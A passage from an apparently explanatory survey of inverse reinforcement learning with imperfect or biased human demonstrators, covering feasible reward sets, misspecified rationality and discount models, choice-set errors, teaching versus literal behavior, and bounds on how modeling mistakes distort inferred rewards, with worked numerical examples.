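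The optimal expert's choice doesn't determine the size of the difference, but the limit on the weaker expert's shortfall caps it. Poiani and colleagues prove that this works only for actions that the weaker expert takes and the optimal expert avoids. A demonstrator who behaves just like the optimal expert adds no information, and neither does one whose limit is so loose that any reward function would satisfy it. The most useful demonstrators therefore behave very differently from the optimal expert but do almost as well.

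### Doing without an expert

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied pedestrians, drop the assumption of an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared ε, which here means the most that they fall short of optimal, not the error in an estimate as it did earlier.

For example, two imperfect doctors might see the same mix of patients as before and share the same c, but one treats patients at 0.4 and above and the other at 0.6 and above. The table shows which values of c remain possible when the observer declares the same maximum shortfall for both.

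| Declared ε | Doctor who treats from 0.4 | Doctor who treats from 0.6 | Both doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.85 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.00125 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 only |
| 0.001 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.51 to 0.69 | None |

In the second row, the observer finds c exactly, although neither doctor uses the best rule for c = 0.5. One is too quick to treat and the other too slow, and the observer knows precisely how much loss each one's error can cause.

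Kim and colleagues extend this idea to decisions with many steps. They describe each demonstrator by the share of time spent on each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. Because ε has no meaning without a scale for the rewards, they require the rewards of all pairs to be nonnegative and sum to 1. A reward function stays in the feasible set if no policy would outperform any demonstrator by more than that demonstrator's declared ε.

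Adding a demonstrator can never make this set larger. It becomes strictly smaller exactly when some remaining reward function would make the new demonstrator look worse than declared. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test that guarantees this:

ε′ < α / |Z|

Here ε′ is the new demonstrator's declared shortfall, |Z| is the number of state-action combinations earlier demonstrators visited, and α (unrelated to the α above) is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on other combinations. The proof uses a reward function that gives 1/|Z| to each combination the earlier demonstrators visited and zero to the rest. This reward function makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, so it was in the set. The new demonstrator falls short by α/|Z| under this reward function, so the observer can discard it if α/|Z| exceeds ε′.

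If earlier demonstrators visited 20 combinations and the new one spends 30 percent of the time elsewhere, any ε′ below 0.015 shrinks the set. An ε′ of 0.1 passes this strict test only if earlier demonstrators visited fewer than ten combinations, since α can't exceed 1. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a demonstrator who fails it may still shrink the set.

### Two guarantees of recovery

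A smaller set of reward functions is useful only if those left in it lead to the right behavior. Kim and colleagues measure this by how far the truly best policy could fall short of optimal under any reward function in the set. If this gap is zero, that policy is optimal under all of them.

One of their guarantees applies when some demonstrator, or some weighted mixture of demonstrators, behaves almost optimally. The gap is then at most the sum of the differences between the mixture's and the best policy's shares of time on each combination, plus the mixture's average declared ε. For example, if the shares differ by 0.06 in total and the average ε is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.08.

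The other guarantee requires no one to be close to optimal. It requires the demonstrators to expose every seriously wrong reward function, meaning one under which the truly best policy falls short by more than some small amount δ. For each of these functions there must be a demonstrator who meets two conditions:

- Under some correct reward function, the demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of the declared ε.
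- The best policy's lead over the demonstrator is larger under the wrong reward function than under the correct one.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.02. Under the wrong reward function, the best policy falls short by more than 0.02 and beats the demonstrator by more than 0.08. The demonstrator therefore falls short by more than 0.1, which exceeds the declared limit, so the observer can discard the wrong function. If every seriously wrong function has such a demonstrator, the gap is at most δ.

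Kim and colleagues describe this as a coverage requirement and show that a finite number of demonstrators can meet it. The declared limits also have to be tight. In the table of doctors, both rows with a possible c use the same two people, but the observer finds c exactly in one row and only a range in the other because the declared ε differs.

The guarantee doesn't contradict the proof that "nearly optimal" fails to identify c, because Laidlaw and Russell consider one doctor, whose shortfall could come from treating too many patients or too few, while Kim and colleagues have many demonstrators, whose limits rule out different reward functions. Kim and colleagues also aim for less, since a gap of zero doesn't mean the observer has found the right reward function. The reward function that gives everything the same value fits any behavior, so it always stays in the set, and the observer needs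 another rule to avoid choosing it. Kim and colleagues choose the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform some policy known to be poor.

### Portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues test their method on a 20-by-20 grid where the aim is to reach a corner. The grid has 20 portals, each of which can carry a traveler from one cell to another. Every simulated demonstrator knows about some of the portals and otherwise takes the best route on foot. For each demonstrator, the observer sees 100 trips of up to 40 steps and declares ε = 0.1.

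They compare the method with maximum-entropy inference, which treats the demonstrators as noisily rational. The table shows how far the truly best policy falls short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower values are better.

| Demonstrators | Feasible sets, 1 demonstrator | Feasible sets, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
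|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the top row, the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and is therefore optimal. The bottom row is the more important test because no demonstrator there knows more than one portal, and 19 of the 20 walk past any given portal. A method that looks for the reward that best explains the typical trip treats this as evidence that the portal isn't worth using. The feasible-set method only requires each demonstrator's behavior to be good enough, regardless of how many others do the same thing.

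In a second experiment, a small language model learned to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer lists up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide." Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder for the others. After training, the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name 63.7 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 percent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3 percent, which is worse than guessing.

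Both experiments suit the method because the demonstrators share one goal and each fails because they don't know something another knows. The maximum-entropy observer also assumed the same rationality parameter, β = 1, for everyone. The results show that combining the demonstrators' limits can work where averaging their behavior fails, but not that it would work with real people whose limits nobody has measured.

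### When the declared shortfall is wrong

If ε is too large, the set contains more reward functions than necessary, but the true one is still among them. An ε that is too small can exclude the true reward function, and more data from the same people won't restore it. Kim and colleagues assume throughout their proofs that the true reward function is not excluded.

Suppose the two doctors' true c is 0.55. The doctor who treats from 0.4 then falls short by about 0.0028. If the observer declares only 0.00125 for this doctor and a safe 0.005 for the other, the values from 0.4 to 0.5 remain. This range excludes the true value, but the observer sees no sign of a mistake. If the observer declares 0.001 for both, no value remains, which at least shows that one of the assumptions is false.

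Choosing ε is difficult because the shortfall depends on the reward function, which the observer is trying to find. A racing team could measure how much slower its young drivers are, but this gives their shortfall only if speed is all that matters. When the shortfall is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a generous ε and lowering it gradually while checking how well the results perform. This still requires an independent way to judge performance.

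The observer could instead estimate each person's errors from their behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) models each demonstrator with a shared reward, a personal distortion of that reward, and a personal noise level, and fits all three to the combined data. This avoids declaring ε, but the best fit isn't unique. If we add any amount to the shared reward and subtract it from everyone's distortion, the predicted behavior stays the same. The data therefore can't separate what people want from a mistake they all share.

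Even a correct feasible set usually contains more than one reward function, and the observer still has to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action whose worst result across all the remaining reward functions is least bad. If c could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a machine that treats patients as if c were 0.4 could fall short by as much as 0.005 per patient. Assuming 0.5 instead limits the shortfall to 0.00125. The observer can also use this worst case to decide whether they know enough to act or should collect more data first.

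### What people reveal while they are still learning

People who are still learning what they like also behave imperfectly. They try options and later drop them, and the way they drop them can reveal how much worse those options were.

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) addresses this problem for bandits, in which someone chooses repeatedly from the same few options and learns from the rewards. One common rule for such a learner is to give each option a score, equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus for unfamiliarity:

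√(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of choices so far and n is how often the learner has tried that option. The learner always picks the option with the higher score. Picking an option lowers its bonus, so over time the two scores stay roughly equal. The difference between the average rewards is therefore about equal to the difference between the bonuses.

Suppose a learner has made 10,000 choices between two options. If they tried the worse option 100 times, its bonus is about 0.43 and the better option's is 0.04, so the better option is worth about 0.39 more. If they tried the worse option 400 times, the difference is only about 0.17. The observer can work this out from the choices without seeing the rewards, but has to know the learner's rule.

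Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, study learners who improve their policy in small steps, always in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. With two options, let p be the probability of choosing the first, and let x be the log-odds of choosing it. Each step changes x by

a · p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₂)

where a is the learning rate. If a = 0.1, p = 0.5 and x rises by 0.05, the first option must be worth 2 more than the second. If a were 0.2, the same step would mean a difference of only 1. This is why the observer needs to know how fast the learner learns, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) explicitly assumes.

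These learners are algorithms, and people may not learn by either rule. Some evidence suggests that the observer doesn't need to know exactly how a person learns. In simulations by Giles and Chan, an observer who assumed the person had finished learning made worse inferences when the person was still learning. An observer who knew the person was learning usually did well, even with the wrong settings for how the person learned.

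## Reading a biased person with the wrong model

Some wrong assumptions about a person cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the person with γ = 0.7 chooses between a near reward r and a far reward R that is ten times as large. They choose the near reward, because they would choose the far one only if R/r were above 17.3. An observer who knows γ concludes, correctly, that R/r is below 17.3. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 expects the person to choose the far reward whenever R/r is above 1.08, so they conclude that R/r is at most 1.08, which is less than a ninth of the true ratio.

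The wrong conclusion is also the more precise one. This suggests that a behavior model that lets the observer infer more from each action may also lead to larger errors when it doesn't fit the person. That holds for several kinds of modeling mistake, but not for all. If it held generally, an observer who was unsure about someone's biases could simply choose the model that lets them infer less.

### Worse than knowing nothing

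An observer who allows for random error can still be misled. Suppose r is 1 and R is equally likely to be 2, 5, 20 or 50, with a true value of 5. The observer assumes γ = 0.99 and Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Under that model, the chance of going near is 30 percent if R is 2 and less than 3 percent if R is 5. After watching the short-sighted person go near twice, the observer assigns a probability of about 0.85 percent to the true value and almost all the rest to R = 2. The log loss is 4.8, compared with 1.39 before watching.

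Chan and colleagues found the same kind of failure in simulations where the observer treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, in both the random environments and the driving task. The damage was far larger than the difference between any two correctly modeled biases, and in some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its prior.

In the paper's icy grid, for example, a person with a short horizon walks to the only reward they can see, but the observer interprets the route as a choice between two rewards. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that route only if the reward they reached were not much smaller than the other one. The observer therefore becomes confident that the other reward isn't much larger, even though the person never considered it.

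An observer can score worse than the prior even when its best guess is right more often than chance, because log loss heavily penalizes confidence in a wrong answer. With four candidates, an observer can improve on the prior's log loss by at most 1.39, while giving the truth a probability of 1 percent gives a loss of 4.6. An observer who always puts 97 percent on a favorite and 1 percent on each of the others has to be right about 70 percent of the time just to match the prior. If the favorite were right 60 percent of the time, the observer would be far better than chance at picking the reward but would still have a worse log loss than the prior.

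The default of β = 10 makes the problem worse, because mistakes that lose a lot of reward are then so rare that the observer has to treat almost every action as deliberate. The comparison therefore combines two wrong assumptions, that the person has no bias and that they make very few errors of any kind.

### A roughly right model

Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases, it made much better inferences than it did under the default assumption of Boltzmann, or noisy, rationality. The observer also did better than the default when it confused two forms of myopia, mistaking a short planning horizon for a low discount factor or the reverse.

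The example of the near and far rewards may explain why. If the observer assumes γ = 0.8 for the person whose γ is 0.7, they place the threshold at 6 and conclude that R/r is below 6. The ratio is actually 10, so this bound is wrong, but it is much closer than 1.08. If they assume γ = 0.6, they conclude that the ratio is below 60, which is true but a loose bound. An observer who assumes any substantial myopia has an explanation for the near choice other than a small far reward.

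This solves only part of the problem, because the Boltzmann default it improves on can be worse than useless. The same work makes the more surprising claim that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one, but Chan and colleagues say that benefiting from irrationality in this way still requires precise models of it. They also see an opportunity to train people to act irrationally, for example myopically, when they demonstrate a task. That would require a precise model too, because a trainee who planned slightly further ahead than instructed would no longer match the observer's model.

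### Too much trust in each choice

An observer using the Boltzmann model can also assume the wrong β. Because behavior depends only on β times the gap in value between the options, an observer who assumes a β twice too high infers gaps half their true size. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, but the error does more damage when the observer already knows part of the reward. In the driving example, overtaking was worth θ − 5, and the observer knew the 5. A driver with θ = 2 and β = 0.5 overtakes 18 percent of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers a gap of −1.5 instead of −3, which implies θ = 3.5, and so picks θ = 4 from the candidates 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. If the driver's β is instead 1 and the observer assumes 0.5, the inferred gap is −6 and the observer picks θ = 0.5. In this example, with unlimited data, assuming too little rationality is no safer than assuming too much.

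With little data, the direction matters a lot. Suppose one option is equally likely to be better or worse than another by 1, and the observer sees a single choice by someone whose β is 1. The prior's log loss is 0.693.

| Assumed β | Average log loss after one choice |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.671 |
| 0.5 | 0.609 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.665 |
| 10 | 2.69 |

Assuming a β ten times too high is much worse than assuming one ten times too low, which wastes most of the information. The person picks the worse option 27 percent of the time, and an observer who assumes β = 10 treats each of these mistakes as evidence of about 22,000 to 1 for the wrong answer.

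*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proves three results that explain the pattern. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes, so assuming a low β does not harm the best guess. As the assumed β rises, the posterior concentrates on fewer reward functions. If the person makes a mistake that lowers their reward by L, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βL), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a mistake that lowers reward by 1, this bound is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 10.

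The study then tests whether measuring β helps. On its grids, where each color carries a reward, the simulated people demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or stop a robot partway along its path. For each type of feedback, the observer first fits β to a few examples where the reward is known, then uses the fitted value to infer an unknown reward. The study measures regret, scaled so that a policy optimal for the true reward scores 0 and acting at random scores 1.

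When the people were both myopic and prone to extremal bias, the default of β = 1 gave a regret of 0.37, the fitted β gave 0.11, and an exact model of both biases gave 0.05. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the improvement over the default is fairly clear, but it is unclear whether the exact model does better than the fitted β. Fitting β also helped with each of these biases alone.

The best β for a myopic person stayed much the same from one reward function to another, so a value measured on known rewards carried over to the unknown one. This did not work for an optimist, whose best β varied with the reward function. For an extreme optimist, no β came close to describing the behavior under any reward function. Even when a Boltzmann model fit well, the observer could not always identify the reward. At γ = 0.1, the model described the myopic person about equally well under every candidate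 reward.

Seven people then took part in a user study. Each worked with five reward functions, which the screen displayed as points per color, so the researchers knew the true reward. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding if the participant didn't press a key. Comparisons had no time limit. The researchers fitted β to a person's feedback on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations compared with using β = 1 (p = 0.02), but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the observer could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are weaker evidence than 35 independent trials would be.

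The study advises guessing β too low rather than too high when a good estimate isn't available, though its own results limit that advice. Underestimating β barely affected regret, but it made the estimated reward values less accurate and led the observer to choose poor questions. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). An observer that assumed β = 1 for both types of feedback undervalued the comparisons and chose its questions poorly.

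### A majority of biased answers

A low β helps the observer discount mistakes that are in the minority, but not a bias that produces most of the answers. Suppose people choose between a correct response and a tempting wrong one, and three out of four choose the wrong one. Whatever the value of β, the rewards that best fit these answers favor the wrong response, by a gap of ln 3 divided by β. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 therefore raises the gap from 1.1 to 11.

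*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* reports a large experiment of this kind. The researchers took questions designed to trigger cognitive biases and created artificial preference labels, three favoring the biased answer for every one favoring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a language model. Whether β was fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the language model gave the correct answer about 1.7 percent of the time, down from 42.4 percent before this training.

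The researchers then set β separately for each label. A second language model estimated how likely the chosen answer was to reflect a bias, and suspect labels got a low β. Accuracy rose to 67.6 percent. Separate values can succeed where a single one fails because they reduce the influence of biased labels relative to correct ones. With three biased labels for each correct one, the best-fitting reward favors the correct answer once the β of the biased labels is less than a third of the β of the correct ones.

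Setting β for each label works only if the judging model can recognize the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judging model detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, the trained model improved on the fixed-β version by more than 80 percentage points. For the four types where the judging model did little better than guessing, the improvement was at most 1 point.

### Options the person never had

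An observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

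In the worst case, the observer learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose someone hates lava but can only choose between a route that crosses five squares of it and one that crosses six, so they take the route with five. If the observer thinks the options were five, two and one, the person seems to have picked the most lava available, and the observer concludes that they like it. If the observer had also counted the six-square route as an option, they could at least have seen that the person avoided the route with the most lava.

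Freedman and colleagues ran simulations on four grids with lava, in which the person always chose the best of their own options. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average by assuming the wrong options instead of knowing the right ones. The "best option" is the best of the options on either list.

| Could the person take the best option? | Options the observer assumes | Average loss |
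|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The first two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would choose the same thing from either list, swapping the true list with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average loss is zero. The last row contains the lava example. Its median loss was zero, as in every other row, but a few cases had very large losses, up to 24.7.

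Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, since this makes the last row less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee but can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. A robot that assumes the person could have kept the cup upright infers that they want to spill. If the robot considers only clumsier movements as alternatives, it infers that the person spilled as little as they could.

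An observer who assumes a person has too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, whereas one who assumes too few at worst learns nothing. The proof supposes that people always pick their best available option and that the observer's short list contains no options the person lacks. Waiting for people to reveal what they can do isn't practical, because people who are trying to teach rarely show their worse options. With two kinds of movement and β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations can be 29 percent or less.

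The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the joystick user belongs in the lower half of the table. With extra options, the robot did 0.228 worse on average when the person couldn't take the best option, but no worse when the person could. A short list is safe only if everything on it is available to the person. Someone who writes a short list by guesswork could easily leave out real options and include imaginary ones, which is the case in the last row.

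### Mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching

The clearest support for the asymmetry comes from cases where a person may or may not be teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person, who is just going somewhere, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. The robot starts at even odds and sees the person take the pavement. It lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third if it assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching. If the person was literal and grass is allowed, a robot that assumes a teacher will be certain of the wrong answer half the time.

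Milli and Dragan prove that this direction of error is always at least as bad as the other when the person and the robot share the same goal. The proof compares three pairs:

- A teacher with a literal-minded robot does at least as well as a literal person with that robot, since teaching is meant to help it.
- A literal person does at least as well with the literal-minded robot as with any other, since that robot responds to them in the best possible way.
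- It follows that a teacher with a literal-minded robot does at least as well as a literal person with a robot that expects teaching.

They also used data from 60 people who moved through grids with safe and dangerous tiles. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others knew that a learner would watch them. As the proof implies, treating the first group as teachers was worse than treating the second group as literal. But even with the people who were trying to teach, the robot that took them literally did slightly better than the one that assumed they were teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant.

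One reason is that people vary. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70 percent of the would-be teachers. In simulations with that mix of people, the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 percent accuracy, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. This variation explains only part of the gap, and Milli and Dragan suspect that people also departed from the teaching model in ways nobody had identified.

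A blend of the literal and teaching models predicted people's actions far better than either model alone, but a robot that used the blend inferred rewards no better. Milli and Dragan show with a small constructed example that better prediction can even lead to worse inference. Predicting common actions correctly improves a model's accuracy even when those actions already make the reward obvious, while inference may depend on rarer actions that could indicate several different rewards.

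### Where neither model is the cautious one

The asymmetry holds only if one of the two models leads to weaker conclusions whatever the person does. Lowering β has this effect in a single choice between two options, because it weakens the conclusion from either choice. Changing the discount factor doesn't, because it moves the point of indifference, which strengthens the conclusion from one choice and weakens the conclusion from the other.

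| Person | Observer assumes | Person goes near | Person goes far |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.99 | R/r below 1.08: may be false | R/r above 1.08: true but weak |
| γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.7 | R/r below 17.3: true but weak | R/r above 17.3: may be false |

A patient person would walk to a far reward worth only twice as much as the near one. An observer who wrongly assumed that the person was myopic would conclude that the far reward was worth more than 17 times as much as the near one. Assuming too much bias can therefore be as harmful as assuming too little.

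Giles and Chan found that an observer infers rewards poorly when it mistakes a learner for someone with settled habits, or the reverse. In both cases, the probability it gave the true reward after 181 trips was barely above its prior of 4 percent. The early trips misled the observer most. When the person really was learning, their behavior gradually approached what the observer expected, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

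The observer can make both mistakes with long-term plans too. Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. A rational person would do it at once or not at all, so after she has waited six days, an observer who assumes noisy rationality is very confident that she doesn't care about it. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident of this. The broader model is safer here because it allows for a second explanation.

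Their other example has the reverse problem, because the person is patient and the observer overlooks the plan. The person spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of day 100. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the person would take it, but the observer would expect them to carry on with the task. Rohin Shah, who included the essay in a series on learning human values, points out in an introductory note that some of these worries arise because the observer sees only a short stretch of someone's life. They would disappear if the observer had the person's entire policy, which would include what the person would do if the shortcut appeared.

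Without that, the record may fit the wrong explanation better than a nearly right one. The observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work gets only one day wrong, while an observer who understands the goal but is slightly wrong about how the person pursues it could easily get two wrong.

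## How much error a small modeling mistake can cause

Most of the wrong models so far have had large errors, such as treating a short-sighted person as patient. Researchers can correct errors that large by studying people more closely, but no model of behavior will ever match a person exactly. An observer therefore needs to know whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right estimate of the reward.

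*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that under certain conditions a small error in the human model can cause only a small error in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to a badly wrong reward. Both results can hold because the papers consider different sets of reward functions and measure error differently.

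### The distance between two models

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a behavior model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behavior. If the person takes action a with probability π(a) and the observer's model gives it probability π̃(a), the divergence is

D = Σ_a π(a) ln( π(a) / π̃(a) )

The KL divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting the person's actions with the observer's model instead of the true one. It is zero when the two models agree. If the person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.02 when the model predicts 5 percent and infinite when the model gives mistakes zero probability.

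The divergence varies with the state and reward parameter, so Hong and colleagues summarize it in two ways. The worst-case divergence is the largest value over all states and all reward parameters. The weighted divergence is the average over the states the person visits, calculated only for the true reward parameter.

### A tiny difference that reverses the answer

Hong and colleagues' negative result is about actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. They prove that, for any behavior model and any record of such actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, even in the worst-case sense, but for whom the observer's estimate is wrong by at least half the range of candidates. Each recorded action has the highest probability density of any action that person could have taken, so the record does not consist of obvious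 flukes.

The example has a single state. The action a is a number between 0 and 1, and its reward is a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ), so the best action rises as θ goes from 0 to 1. The observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, sees the single action a = 1 and infers that θ is close to 1.

The real person is also Boltzmann-rational, except that if θ is below 0.001, actions in a tiny window around a = 1 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts. An observer who knew this would conclude from the same action that θ is close to 0. If the window is a trillionth wide, the person chooses an action inside it only about three times in 10,000 choices, and the divergence is below 0.01. Narrowing the window further shrinks the divergence toward zero without changing the conclusion, because the likelihood depends only on the exact action the observer saw.

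Real people are unlikely to have such a spike in their behavior exactly where the observer looks. A longer record from this person would also correct the mistake, since nearly all the other actions would fall outside the window. To mislead an observer with a longer record, the proof needs a different person, whose behavior has a spike at every recorded action. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice. The construction rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable person, but a guarantee for people whose behavior varies smoothly with the reward is still possible.

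### When the error stays in proportion

Their positive result assumes that behavior is strongly log-concave in θ. For a single parameter, this means that if we plot the log-probability of any action against θ, the curve bends downward everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number c. The likelihood of any record then has one peak and falls away on both sides. Under this assumption, the inferred parameter θ̃ and the true parameter θ* satisfy

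average of (θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the weighted divergence. With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability that the observer's model, with parameter θ, gives to the person's actions. The observer chooses θ̃ at the peak of L, where the slope is zero. Since L bends downward at a rate of at least c, it must drop by at least (c/2)(θ̃ − θ*)² on the way from θ̃ to θ*:

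(c/2)(θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ L(θ̃) − L(θ*)

Now let D(θ) be the divergence of the model with parameter θ from the person's behavior. By the definition of D, L(θ) is a constant minus D(θ), so

L(θ̃) − L(θ*) = D(θ*) − D(θ̃) ≤ D(θ*)

The last step holds because a divergence is never negative. Combining the two lines and multiplying by 2/c gives the theorem.

This argument requires only the observer's model to be log-concave. Hong and colleagues state the theorem for finite records and also assume that the person's policy is log-concave. Their proof has a gap, because its last step treats a quantity as a divergence even though it can be negative. The version for unlimited data avoids that step.

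We can test the bound with a choice between an action worth θ and one worth 0. Suppose θ = 2 and β = 1, so the person takes the better action 88 percent of the time. The observer knows this rate exactly but assumes the wrong β. Since behavior depends only on βθ, the observer infers that θ is 2 divided by the assumed β. In the table, c is the smallest curvature between the inferred θ and the true one.

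| Assumed β | Inferred θ | Squared error | Divergence | c | Bound on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.82 | 0.033 | 0.0020 | 0.11 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.071 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.59 | 0.0054 | 220 |

The bound is nearly exact when β is off by 10 percent but useless when β is four times too high, so it works best for the small mistakes considered here. Because the theorem limits the squared error, the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the upper limit on the error.

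### What the guarantee depends on

In this example, the curvature at θ is β²p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of the better action. This is the Fisher information, the earlier measure of how much a single choice reveals about θ. So when behavior reveals little about the reward, the observer has little protection against modeling mistakes. If the model predicts the same behavior at every θ, as it does for a rational person in this choice, c is zero and there is no guarantee.

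A bias that makes behavior more informative can thus also make inference more tolerant of small modeling errors. But the bound depends on the divergence as well as on c. A model with a high β predicts very few mistakes, so the divergence is large if the person makes more than predicted.

The observer doesn't know θ, so c has to hold for every candidate value. With an assumed β of 2, allowing θ to be as high as 4 lowers c to 0.0013 and raises the bound from 3.7 to about 190. If θ can be arbitrarily large, no positive c works. Even the simplest Boltzmann model therefore satisfies the assumption only when the range of θ is limited.

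Some sensible behavior violates log-concavity even within limits. Log-concavity implies that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises cannot become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6. An observer who often sees the person go up could explain it by two separate values, such as θ = 2 and θ = 8, and a small error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

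For two kinds of bias, Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence itself. If the person has wrong beliefs about the dynamics, then

D ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and Δ_P is the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the next-state probabilities the person believes in and those the observer assumes. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, then

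D ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

These bounds can be very large. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the second bound is 200, whereas mistaking β = 1 for β = 2 in the table produced a divergence of only 0.13. The formulas are more useful for showing that the bound shrinks in proportion to the mistake than for estimating the error in a real case.

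### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues then checked whether errors stay small in practice. They began with three grids in which a simulated person tries to reach a goal worth θ = 3. The observer considers 64 values of θ between 1 and 4 and assumes the person is noisily rational. Lava squares trap the person and give no reward. A waypoint, usually easier to reach than the goal, also traps the person but gives a reward of 1 per step. Thirty percent of moves go in an unintended direction.

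Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer. Others discounted too heavily and preferred the waypoint. The divergence and the error in θ both grew with the bias, and a small divergence always came with a small error. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. In one grid, the error caused by a mistaken belief about slipping grew much faster than in the other two, and the divergence also grew faster.

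The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 actions. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly.

For the last test, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human behavior. They gave the observer a series of models that ranged from near-perfect play to this human policy. The closer the model came to the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position, and no small modeling error produced a large mistake.

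This evidence is encouraging but limited. The models improved by moving straight toward the right answer, whereas a researcher who refines a model by guesswork may get one aspect of behavior right and another wrong. Pooling the ten players also hid the differences between them. In every experiment, the observer had to infer only one number, which leaves few ways for a wrong reward to be mistaken for the right one.

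### A test that covers every reward function

Skalse and Abate ask whether the observer succeeds for every possible true reward function. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they count the observer as successful if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order. For each common model, the table shows whose rewards the observer can successfully infer when using the right discount factor and transition probabilities.

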